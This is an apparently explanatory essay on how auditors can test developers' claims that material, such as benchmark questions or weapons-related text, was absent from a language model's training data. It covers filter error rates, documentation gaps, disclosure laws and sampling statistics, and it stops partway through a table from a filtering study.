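# Auditing What a Model Was Never Shown During Pretraining

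## What it means to say that a model never saw something

A large language model learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Its developers decide what that collection includes. Many exclude questions from the tests they will later use to grade the model. Some exclude biology relevant to weapons, or websites whose owners objected. A developer's statement that certain material was not in the model's training data is an absence claim. Regulators, rights holders and researchers all have reasons to check such claims, but the first difficulty is that people mean different things by "the model never saw it".

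### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model trains on a body of general text called the corpus, much of it from the web. The last is post-training, in which the model learns from examples of good answers and then, through reinforcement learning, from scores on its own attempts. Many developers now add midtraining between the two, a shorter stage that mixes code, mathematics and instruction-style material into the general text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) points out that midtraining has no standard definition, so it helps to ask each developer what the word covers.

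Pretraining accounts for around 97% of the tokens (words or parts of words) used to train Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training took about 45 billion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). But a claim that a model never saw something during pretraining does not cover the later stages. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the test questions of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

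### How a filter decides

Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so developers rely on a filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents or tokens to keep out of the corpus. The simplest rule is a word list. The makers of C4, a widely used web corpus, originally dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad words". A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer picks a threshold. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used a classifier that scores text from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and tried removing everything above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. They stress that "toxic" here means only that a document triggered the classifier, and a human reader might disagree. They also distinguish filters that select what to remove from filters that select what to keep. The second kind removes everything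 else, including material that nobody thought about.

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 documents contains 50 about growing dangerous pathogens. Those 50 are the target material. A classifier scores all 1,000, and the developer tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Documents removed | Target material among them | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
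| 0.8 | 40 | 30 | 30/50 = 60% | 30/40 = 75% |
| 0.4 | 120 | 48 | 48/50 = 96% | 48/120 = 40% |

Recall is the share of the target material that the filter removed. Precision is the share of the removed material that was target material. With the lower threshold, the filter misses 2 target documents instead of 20, but it removes 72 harmless documents instead of 10.

Recall matters most for an absence claim, and even high recall can leave many target documents behind. In a corpus with a million target documents, 96% recall misses 40,000. In practice nobody knows the true number of target documents, so an auditor has to estimate recall from a sample. A mediocre classifier can still be adequate. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a lower threshold could make up for poor labels given enough pretraining compute, though this reduced precision.

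### Routes to absence

Filtering is only one way for material to go missing. WebText, the corpus for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, shows several at once. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI built it.

- Nobody wrote the material down, or nobody collected it. For WebText, OpenAI gathered only pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated at 3 "karma" or more. The rest of the web never came into question.
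- The site blocked the crawler. Copies on other sites may still get in.
- The licence ruled the text out. Quotations and summaries of it elsewhere can remain.
- A filter removed it. OpenAI took out non-English pages, and also every Wikipedia page, because so many tests draw on Wikipedia.
- Deduplication removed it. This normally deletes surplus copies and keeps one, so the information survives.
- The developer masked it token by token, leaving the document in place but training the model on only part of it.
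- It appeared too late. WebText contains no links created after December 2017.

How a document came to be missing from the pretraining data affects what an auditor can do. An auditor can sample the documents a filter removed, if they were kept, but has nothing to inspect when no crawler fetched the page.

### Four claims of rising strength

An absence claim can mean any of the following:

1. This string was absent. A given run of words occurs nowhere in the data.
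2. This document was absent, in every copy and version.
3. This information was absent, in any wording or language.
4. The model lacks this ability.

Most published checks test whether a string appears in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters with GPT-4, and Meta for shared runs of eight tokens with Llama 3, to find test questions in the training data. Liu and colleagues pretrained a model, collected the 50-token passages whose second half it could reproduce from the first, deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of them. For each passage they looked up, the corpus still held near-duplicates, differing by a few characters, that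 the filter had let through. Under the strictest filter, which deleted any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a passage, about 1% of the completions survived. As the filters became stricter, the surviving completions were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

Removing every version of a document does not remove its content. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, plus all of its post-training data, for reworded equivalents of test problems, meaning items from which a learner could pick up the solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. None of the published clean-up procedures they ran removed more than about 6.5% of these matched pairs. They used a language model to label the pairs. In a hand-checked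 sample, it missed 30% of the pairs in one CodeForces category and seldom flagged a false one, so the true CodeForces share is probably higher. Equivalents of MBPP problems are easy to find, since its tasks include flattening a nested list, which any large body of code will contain somewhere. Still, reworded problems from a reasoning test raised scores on its other, unseen problems by 10 to 11 percentage points when they made up 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real training data.

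A text search can also miss test questions that appear in the training data in translation. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) trained models on translated test questions and then scored them on the English originals. Scores rose markedly, and they rose more with French, German, Italian or Spanish versions than with Chinese, Japanese or Korean ones.

A model can even learn a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No known city in the data lay within 2,000 kilometres of the unnamed place. When asked afterwards, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and say that it was in France. The paper calls the effect unreliable, particularly for smaller models and more complex patterns. The third claim is so hard to establish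 because the information was present but spread over thousands of examples, so a search for a document that stated the fact would have found nothing.

A model's inability to answer a question also doesn't show that the answer was absent from its training data. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of model on the same dataset, WebText, and the smallest learned less from it than the largest. On a set of factual questions, the smallest did no better than 1.0%, the score of a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of question, while the largest got 4.1% right.

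### GPT-2's French

The best-known case of material slipping past a filter was accidental. OpenAI had removed non-English pages from WebText, so GPT-2 should have learned no French. Radford and colleagues still tested it on translation by giving it a few pairs of English and French sentences, then a new sentence, and taking the first sentence it wrote as its translation. They scored the results in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human translation.

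GPT-2 scored 5 when translating English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. It scored 11.5 when translating French into English, beating several systems designed to learn translation without paired sentences, though the best of those scored 33.5. The gap between the two directions makes sense because a model with excellent English needs only a rough grasp of the French to produce a plausible English sentence.

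The result surprised the team, who ran a language detector over the corpus and found 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of text. That is about one part in 4,000, and about 500 times less French than in the corpora used in earlier work of this type. Much of the French they print as examples sits inside English pages, such as a man's remark that the word "perfume" is "somewhat better in French", a politician's remark with its translation, and a patent notice with its meaning. It was therefore roughly true that the corpus had no French pages, but it did contain French, and the model had learned some, though how much depended on the direction of translation.

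Radford and colleagues did not train a second GPT-2 without the fragments, so the link between the fragments and the ability is an inference. Later studies support it. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, estimated that six supposedly English corpora each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, even though one had already been filtered by language. RoBERTa performed better in a language when its data contained more of that language, but the relation was weaker for two other models. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found over 30 million accidental translation pairs in the corpus of Google's PaLM. Small versions of PaLM trained without the pairs scored 7.4 BLEU lower on average when translating from well-represented languages into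 English with no examples in the prompt.

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test. They trained models from scratch with and without the documents that mix two languages, about 2% of the corpus. Without those documents, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. When they put back only the documents that contain a text and its translation, a seventh of what they had removed, the score rose to 20.2. The score of 9.8 is still well above zero. The models with that score had read billions of words of French on its own, which GPT-2 never did, and they evidently learned to connect the languages with few or no paired examples. Some mixed documents may also have escaped the filter.

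In the PaLM experiments, removing the pairs hurt a model with 8 billion parameters less than one with 1 billion. Rathi and Radford, who cite GPT-2's French as a reason to filter tokens rather than whole documents, found instead that filtering medical text hurt larger models more. They measured a different effect, the extra computing needed to reach the same predictive accuracy, and I would not draw a general rule about size from either result.

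### What different levels of access allow

According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI published neither the WebText corpus nor the code that built it, so outsiders cannot rerun the language detector on the corpus. What an auditor can establish depends heavily on what the developer shares.

An auditor who has the corpus can search for strings, look for rewordings, and sample what the filter left in. The search takes a manageable amount of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight GPUs to index 260 gigabytes for a search by meaning. But the search has to cover the data actually used for pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues released both a pool of 9 trillion tokens and the pretraining mix of roughly 6 trillion drawn from it, and only the mix is relevant. With enough money, an auditor can also train a second model with the material added or removed. Without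 that second model, the corpus gives direct evidence on the first three claims and only indirect evidence on the fourth.

Many developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but keep the training data private. An auditor can then measure the probability that the model gives to each word of a text, examine its internal activity, and train it further to see how fast missing knowledge comes back. The auditor can't recover a list of the training documents from the weights. Some companies don't release the weights but sell further training of their models, which gives an auditor part of this access. The GPT-3.5 experiment in *Connecting the Dots* used such a service from OpenAI.

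An auditor who can see only a model's answers can question the model or use membership inference, which means guessing from its behaviour whether it trained on a given text. The method in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) gives the model the opening of a text, collects several continuations, and measures how closely they match the real one. A close match suggests that the model saw the text but does not prove it. Liu and colleagues, who retrained models on purged corpora, also trained models on altered copies of a passage, with words removed or capitals scrambled, so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. Some of these models still reproduced the passage word for word. A model that performs a task reliably has the ability, so answers can refute the fourth claim. Answers alone cannot establish any of the four claims,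 because a model may also fail when the question is badly worded or when it has been trained to decline.

### The order of work

It makes sense to begin with the documentary steps, because they take little work and help the auditor decide where to focus the more demanding ones. An auditor without the corpus has to rely largely on the developer's word for the third and fourth steps, and should put more effort into the last three.

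1. State the claim. Write down the material, the training stages, and which of the four strengths the developer is asserting.
2. Read the record of sources, filters and cutoff dates.
3. Test the filter on documents that people have labelled by hand, and estimate its recall and precision.
4. Check the corpus for leftovers, including rewordings and translations, and confirm that the model trained on that corpus.
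5. Probe the model for the missing knowledge. Include a positive control, a test on material that it certainly saw, to show that the probe can detect knowledge at all.
6. Test recovery: supply the material in the prompt or through further training, and measure how much of the ability returns and at what cost.
7. Test conduct. Find out how the model behaves on the subject it knows little about, and whether its good behaviour lasts once it has the knowledge.

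## Documenting what was left out

### Datasheets and data cards

Most written records of training data descend from a format designed to describe what a dataset contains. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and test results. It asks dataset builders why the dataset exists, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and who will maintain it. Builders are meant to answer by hand, so that they think about their choices as they go. *Data Cards* (2022) offers a related framework with templates that each organisation adapts. It is meant to capture facts that nobody could learn by examining the data, which would include what the builders removed.

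A few of the datasheet questions are about missing material. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) answers them for Salamandra, a family of models trained on 35 European languages and computer code.

| Datasheet question | Answer for Salamandra |
| --- | --- |
| Is the dataset a sample of something larger, and if it is unrepresentative, why? | A sample of many sources, with Spain's co-official languages doubled and code halved |
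| Is any information missing from individual documents? | Nothing significant |
| Did the team clean the data, for instance by removing documents? | Yes, with a quality filter and a harmful-content filter |
| Did the team save the raw data? | No |
| Is the filtering software available? | Yes, as open source |

A datasheet can report that a filtered corpus has nothing significant missing, because "Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.) tells respondents to leave deliberate removals out of that answer. These belong under cleaning, where respondents need only give "a description". A team can answer every question in good faith without stating what subject a filter targeted, how many documents it removed or how often it was wrong. The questions about errors and offensive content concern what remains in the dataset. No question covers which websites blocked the crawler, although a builder might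 mention them when explaining why a sample is unrepresentative.

A datasheet also describes a dataset, not a model, so a developer could publish a thorough one for the pretraining corpus and nothing for the later stages. Gebru and colleagues say they never intended datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes extending datasheets for security purposes, and counts their existing questions on preprocessing and sensitive data as a start.

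Salamandra's answers on cleaning are more specific than the format requires. The team scored each web document for quality and excluded any that scored below 0.8. To remove harmful and adult content, they filtered one large web source, Colossal OSCAR, using a score based on how well a language model predicts the text. They name the score but give no cutoff. They also warn that catching all adult content is nearly impossible without excessive filtering, which could harm some demographic groups.

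Nobody can now look through the removed documents, because the Barcelona Supercomputing Center kept no raw data and will not release the corpus. An auditor could download the public sources again and run the open-source filters over them, but would have to guess the cutoff for harmful content. The team's own crawls and the text it received under private agreements would be even harder to reconstruct. The team also reports making no changes to the content of individual documents, but elsewhere mentions efforts to "filter or anonymize" sensitive data. Anonymizing a document changes its content, so an auditor would need to ask whether any documents were altered.

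### What Olmo 3's counts reveal and hide

The Olmo 3 team published a count for each step. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and filtered them down to 38.7 billion. The steps ran in this order:

| Step | What the rule examines | Documents removed (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web address | Banned words in the address, aimed at spam and adult sites | 2.3 |
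| Length | Very short or very long documents | 103.4 |
| Symbols | Too few letters and digits | 56.5 |
| Repetition | Text that repeats itself | 32.1 |
| Line edits | Documents with nothing left after the removal of boilerplate lines | 7.1 |
| English | Language score below 0.65 | 6.2 |
| Sentences | Too few sentences, or too many odd ones | 9.3 |
| Quality classifier | A quality score | 0.0 |

Rules on length, symbols and repetition account for almost nine in ten of the counted removals, and none of those rules depends on what a document is about. Only the address filter targeted a subject, and it made about 1% of the removals. It checked only web addresses, so an adult story on a site with an innocuous address would have passed. No step targeted weapons biology or any other hazardous science. If Olmo 3 turned out to know little about such a subject, an auditor would have no reason, from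 this part of the record, to credit a safety filter.

The team sorted documents into 24 topics only after filtering and deduplication, so only the 9.7 billion remaining documents have topic labels. The 103 billion documents that failed the length rule could be empty pages, product listings or short posts from a patients' forum. The table also doesn't record who wrote the removed documents, so readers can't tell from the counts whether the rules affected one group of writers more than another.

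The order of the steps also affects the counts. Ettinger and colleagues note that the filters are commutative, so the same documents survive in any order. But a document that would fail several rules is counted only under the first one applied. The English filter removed 6.2 billion documents, but the crawl presumably held more non-English documents than that, because earlier rules had already removed about four-fifths of the pool.

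The zero in the last row is misleading on its own because the classifier only scored documents at that stage. The team discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of each web topic later, when they mixed the final corpus. Deduplication had also cut the pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Most of the removed documents were exact copies, so removing them lost no information. But among near-copies, the team kept only the most recently crawled version, so a paragraph that a site's owner had since deleted could disappear from the corpus with the older page. The final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents.

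The table's rows add up to 216.9 billion removals, but its opening and closing totals imply 213.9 billion. The most likely explanation is an outdated starting figure, because the table's percentages fit a starting pool of nearly 256 billion, which would close the gap. The 3 billion discrepancy is small relative to the total, but larger than everything the address filter removed.

The Olmo 3 team documented a removal by subject in more detail for its academic PDFs. They wanted to remove documents with sensitive personal information, such as government ID numbers, unless they were of a type meant for the public. They would keep a conference paper that names its authors' employers, for example, but remove a bank statement. One language model checked the first page of each document for personal information, and a smaller one judged the document type from the first 5,000 characters. The filter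 removed 4.9% of the documents, leaving 148 million. From this record, an auditor can learn what the filter targeted, how it worked and how much it removed. The auditor can also see that neither model would have read a bank statement attached on page 40 of a report.

The record's greatest strength may be that outsiders can repeat the web filtering. Common Crawl is public, and the team released its data-processing code. The filtering cost about $11,300 in rented computing, so an auditor with a modest budget could run it again, keep what it removes, and label a sample by topic. The labels would need checking by hand, because the team's topic classifier recognised only 57.5% of the adult documents in a held-out test.

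### Finer counts, and none

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) give an even more detailed account in *FLUX*, which describes a filtering pipeline for web text. They ran the pipeline on 10,000 files from one Common Crawl release and counted both documents and tokens for each filter. They also reported the cutoffs, such as a minimum of 50 words and a maximum of 100,000.

The amount of data a filter removes can look very different when counted in documents than in tokens. The minimum-length rule removed 9 million documents containing 469 million tokens. The maximum-length rule removed only 5,969 documents, but they contained 1.8 billion tokens, almost four times as much text. A record that counted only documents would make the maximum-length rule look trivial, although that rule may have discarded whole books.

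Text that a filter removes may still be kept elsewhere. The language filter removed 81% of the tokens, and Gowtham and colleagues moved that text to a separate multilingual collection. If a developer later trains on that collection, the model will see the text. The filter also leaves some foreign text in the English corpus by design, because it scores each document as a whole and keeps anything at 0.65 or above. In the team's example, a document with 400 bytes of English and 600 of French scores 0.70 and stays. Scoring line by line would have given 0.38 and excluded it, but the team found that the looser rule kept more text and produced a slightly better model. French reached GPT-2 in the same way, but here the rule is documented, so an auditor can expect some French in the corpus.

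Even these counts do not balance, because the removals and the final corpus together fall 9.4 billion tokens short of the starting total, a gap equal to a quarter of the final corpus. The percentages beside the web-address filters, which target adult sites, fit a total of about 6.4 billion tokens rather than the 425 billion the team started with, so those rows may describe a smaller sample. As with Olmo 3, an auditor can rely least on the numbers for the filters that come closest to judging subject matter.

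Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining. It covers safety filtering during pretraining in one paragraph. Reflection removed duplicates to reduce memorisation, filtered out "not safe for work" content, and scrubbed sensitive personal information. The report gives no counts, cutoffs or error rates for these steps. Its introduction refers to filtering "harmful content", but the paragraph on filtering names no other categories of removed content. That paragraph ends with a plan for future filtering to include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests that Beam's filter had no separate detector for, say, weapons biology. An auditor should not take the report as claiming that this subject was absent from the pretraining data.

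The brevity is striking because Reflection measured its other filters with care. The company reports that its English web text shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after deduplication, 14.9 trillion after rule-based filters and 6.7 trillion after a quality classifier. Its filter for detecting blank pages in scanned documents had a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%. But the company doesn't report how reliably it can detect harmful pages. There may be good reasons to withhold a word list or a classifier that would help people find dangerous text, but those reasons hardly apply to a count or an error rate.

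### What the law requires

Disclosure laws now require some of this documentation. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Companies list their large public datasets, the web domains they scraped most, and when their crawlers ran. In the last part, on data processing, they describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and what they did to avoid or remove illegal content.

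Under the EU AI Act's template, a company must describe its measures, such as blocklists or classifiers, but not the material they removed. The template doesn't require removal counts, cutoffs or error rates. It also has no compulsory field for text that is legal but hazardous, such as a published paper on making a virus more transmissible. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, and gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

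California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must state whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose, which indirectly covers removal. A sentence saying that the company filtered its data to improve safety would seem to satisfy this requirement. The law covers only systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, whereas the European duty has no such earliest date. The Californian summary also gives an auditor less information about missing data than the European one does.

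Voluntary disclosure has not filled this gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored major developers on how much they publish about their models. The average was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in the 2024 edition, which used different criteria. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

### A model exclusion record

None of these formats gives an auditor everything needed to test an absence claim, so a developer should publish a separate record of what it excluded for each absence claim it makes. Each record should be attached to the model rather than to a dataset. The entries below are invented examples for a filter meant to remove material about dangerous pathogens.

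| Field | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Target definition | Methods for growing, enhancing or spreading dangerous pathogens. General virology, public-health advice and news are not targets. |
| Filter version and threshold | Word list, version 3, then classifier, version 2.1. The filter removes documents that score 0.4 or more. |
| Counts by stage, in order | Of 4 billion documents, the word list sent 9 million to the classifier, which removed 1.2 million (2.1 billion tokens). |
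| Retained sample of removals | 5,000 removed documents, chosen at random, under restricted access. Addresses and digital fingerprints of the rest. |
| Measured error rates | Recall 96% and precision 40% for both steps together, on documents labelled by two biologists. |
| Languages covered | Tested in English and Spanish. Applied to 40 other languages without testing. |
| Later training data | Same filter applied in midtraining. Post-training data not filtered; includes 3,000 questions about pathogens, answered with refusals. |

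The target definition comes first because every other entry depends on it. "Harmful content" is too vague a definition for anyone to count what the filter missed. A usable definition also specifies what the filter should keep, since otherwise nobody can tell a wrong removal from a correct one.

The version matters because pipelines change while keeping their names. Gowtham and colleagues tried four configurations before settling on the final one. Two of the four rejected whole documents using the "bad words" list from C4, and the final version dropped that list. Two corpora built a few months apart with a pipeline of the same name could therefore differ in the material an auditor cares about.

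Counts should include text removed by filters that other people applied earlier. Salamandra's listed sources include part of FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset whose makers used a classifier to select educational text. According to Gowtham and colleagues, that kind of selection often keeps less than 10% of the text. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which developed Salamandra, could report every removal it made and still account for only a small part of the text removed from that source. If the earlier filter's counts are unavailable, the record should name the filter and note that its counts are missing.

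The retained sample is the field developers most often lack and the most useful one for an outside auditor, who can read the removed documents and judge them. If several filters ran, the developer should sample each filter's removals separately. A random sample of 1,000 from all of Olmo 3's removals would contain only about 11 from the address filter. A developer may have no right to keep some removed material, such as illegal images or pages whose owners asked for deletion. For these it can keep a count, the reason for removal and, where lawful, a digital fingerprint that allows a later match without storing the content.

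Documentation should explain how error rates were measured, since recall depends on which documents people labelled and who labelled them. It should also report recall separately for each language. A classifier trained on English may miss a French translation of a document it would have caught in English, and a single overall recall figure would hide that.

The record should cover later training data because post-training often returns to the subject that the filter removed. Reflection trained one of Beam's two teacher models on harmful requests and jailbreak attempts covering every harm area in its policy, then merged the teachers' behaviour into the final model. This training was meant to teach refusal, and a refusal need not reveal any dangerous detail. But the requests can contain technical terms and partial facts, and an auditor who later finds that the model recognises them should know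 where they could have come from.

A developer can fill in any field wrongly, by accident or on purpose. Cryptographic records of training could eventually tie the entries to the data the model used. Without such records, outsiders can test the retained sample and the error rates more directly than the other entries, by labelling documents and comparing the results with the developer's figures.

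## Measuring what a filter missed

A developer's recall figure is only an estimate, and it deserves more trust if someone has also read a sample of the text that the filter kept. Measuring what a filter missed takes five steps:

1. Define the target. Write down what counts and what does not, with borderline cases. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, counted symptoms, treatments and virology as medical, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy.
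2. Label a test set. People who know the subject read documents and mark each one as target or harmless.
3. Choose a threshold. Use some of the labelled documents to choose it and the others to estimate recall and precision. Using the same documents for both makes the filter look better than it is.
4. Run the filter over the whole corpus, and store the score of every document.
5. Sample the retained text. Draw documents at random from what the filter kept, read them, and count the misses.

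Lawyers have had the same problem for decades. In a large lawsuit, each side has to find the relevant documents in a collection too big to read, and software does much of the searching. Lawyers use the term "elusion" for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021, *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*). Step 5 estimates the same quantity for a filter.

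Grossman and Cormack (2021), writing about legal search in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that if reviewers know or can guess how the software classified a document, the resulting estimate can be wrong by any amount. An auditor should therefore mix removed and retained documents and hide the filter's scores from reviewers. Experts also disagree. Grossman and Cormack put a good result at about 65% recall and 65% precision, roughly what one expert would score against a second expert's labels. A well-defined hazard may have clearer boundaries than legal relevance, but an auditor should still have several people label the same documents and report how often they agree.

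### When the target is rare

Developers often test a classifier on similar numbers of target and harmless documents. In a real corpus, harmless documents may outnumber target documents by a thousand to one. Suppose that 100,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million are on target, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly removes 2% of everything else. The same filter performs very differently on the two collections:

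| | Balanced test set | Corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target documents | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless documents | 1,000 | 99.9 million |
| Target documents removed | 950 | 95,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 20 | about 2 million |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 98% | 4.5% |
| Target documents left | 50 | 5,000 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. This filter has an F1 score of 0.96 on the test set and 0.09 on the corpus. To reach even 50% precision on the corpus, it can wrongly remove at most about one harmless document in a thousand. A test set with 1,000 harmless documents can't measure an error rate that low, because the filter would make only about one such error on it.

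A filter's recall doesn't depend on how rare the target documents are. If it has 95% recall on a test set, it would have the same recall on the corpus if the target documents in the two were similar, but often nobody has checked whether they are.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) used a safety classifier to score about 500 million documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and an audit found that the classifier had very low precision. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-graded 975 of the documents that had scored 5. It confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign, including safety data sheets and source code. An absence claim depends on what the classifier missed among the documents below the threshold. Minder and colleagues point out that their audit doesn't measure this, because every document they re-graded had scored 3 or more.

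### What a clean sample shows

In the example, the filter keeps about 97.9 million documents, of which 5,000 are misses. An auditor reads 10,000 of the kept documents, chosen at random, and finds no target material. This is weak evidence that the filter caught everything, because a random sample of this size would contain none of the 5,000 misses 60% of the time.

When a sample of retained documents contains no misses, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of misses among all retained documents. If that share is *p*, the chance of drawing *n* documents without finding a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that gives at least a 5% chance of this result is very close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. It credits the rule to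 a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

If all 10,000 sampled documents are clean, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Across 97.9 million documents, that allows up to about 29,000 misses. If the filter removed 95,000 target documents, the sample shows only that recall is at least 76%, well short of 95% recall.

To bring the bound down to 5,000 misses, the auditor must read a sample of about 59,000 documents and find no misses. At two minutes each, that would take one person about a year of full-time work. The filter would also have to be much better than the claim requires. A filter that left exactly 5,000 misses would pass this test only one time in twenty. For an even chance of passing, it could leave only about 1,150, a recall of nearly 99%. A single miss in the sample would raise the bound to about 7,900.

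Sample sizes customary in other fields are too small to be useful here. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among legal reviewers on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points. In this corpus, 2 percentage points is nearly 2 million documents, about twenty times the number of target documents present before filtering.

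The rule of three also assumes that the reader recognises every target document. If the reader catches only 65% of them, the clean sample of 10,000 supports an upper bound of about 45,000 misses, not 29,000. It helps to mix some known target documents into the sample and measure what share the reader finds.

The sample must also be fresh. Suppose an auditor finds two misses, the developer lowers the threshold until the filter catches both, and the auditor checks the same sample again. The auditor now finds no misses, but only because the developer adjusted the filter to fit that sample. Lewis and colleagues analyse a related bias in legal searches that stop as soon as a sample suggests they have found enough. In their simplest example, a search that stops once it has found five of a sample of ten relevant documents has found, on average, only about 45% of all the relevant documents.

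An auditor usually has information beyond the clean sample, including the filter's recall on the test set. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for combining such information with the sample in a Bayesian calculation, and warn that deliberately cautious bounds can lead to poor decisions. In an audit, however, the developer and a sceptical outsider may start from different assumptions. It seems best to publish the plain bound next to any such calculation, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the assumptions.

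### Sampling by score

Random sampling is inefficient because nearly every document the auditor reads is harmless. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number of labels needed to estimate recall with a given precision is inversely proportional to the target's frequency. By their formula, estimating a recall of 95% with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes about 119 labelled target documents. If one document in a thousand is a target, the auditor has to label about 119,000 documents to find that many.

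The auditor can use the stored scores to reduce the amount of reading, through a method called importance sampling. Misses are likely to be concentrated just below the threshold, so the auditor reads more of the documents there. To correct for this oversampling, the auditor weights each miss by the number of documents it represents.

Suppose the filter removes everything that scores 0.4 or more, and the 5,000 misses are distributed as follows. The auditor doesn't know the numbers in the third column.

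| Score | Retained documents | Misses among them | Documents read | Misses the auditor can expect to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 1 million | 4,500 | 5,000 | 22 or 23 |
| Below 0.1 | 96.9 million | 500 | 5,000 | almost certainly none |

Each document read in the upper band represents 200 documents, so finding 22 misses there gives an estimate of 4,400, with a standard error of a little under 1,000. Finding 22 misses by random sampling would take about 440,000 labels instead of 5,000. Marchant and Rubinstein also revise the sampling after each batch of labels. Their method matched or beat the four alternatives they tried on six of the seven test problems. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) adapts importance sampling to rare categories and very small numbers of labels.

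The saving depends on the classifier's low scores being roughly right. In the lower band, 5,000 clean documents give an upper bound of about 58,000 misses, twice the 29,000 from the plain random sample. Finding one miss there would add more than 19,000 to the estimate. Importance sampling gives a good estimate of the near misses but can't rule out a large group of target documents that the classifier scored close to zero, such as documents in a language it had never seen. To look for those, the auditor needs another way to pick out suspicious documents that doesn't share the classifier's weaknesses, such as a search by meaning or a list of technical terms in several languages.

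### Anthropic's filtering study

In August 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a study of filtering for real hazards. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several kinds of classifier:

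| Classifier | How it judges a document | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies written rules (two versions) | Very high |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in weapons text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | Very high |
| Fine-tuned | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, gives a score | Moderate |
| FastText | Looks at words and word pairs | Low |
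| Name matching | Measures the density of listed dangerous names | Lowest |

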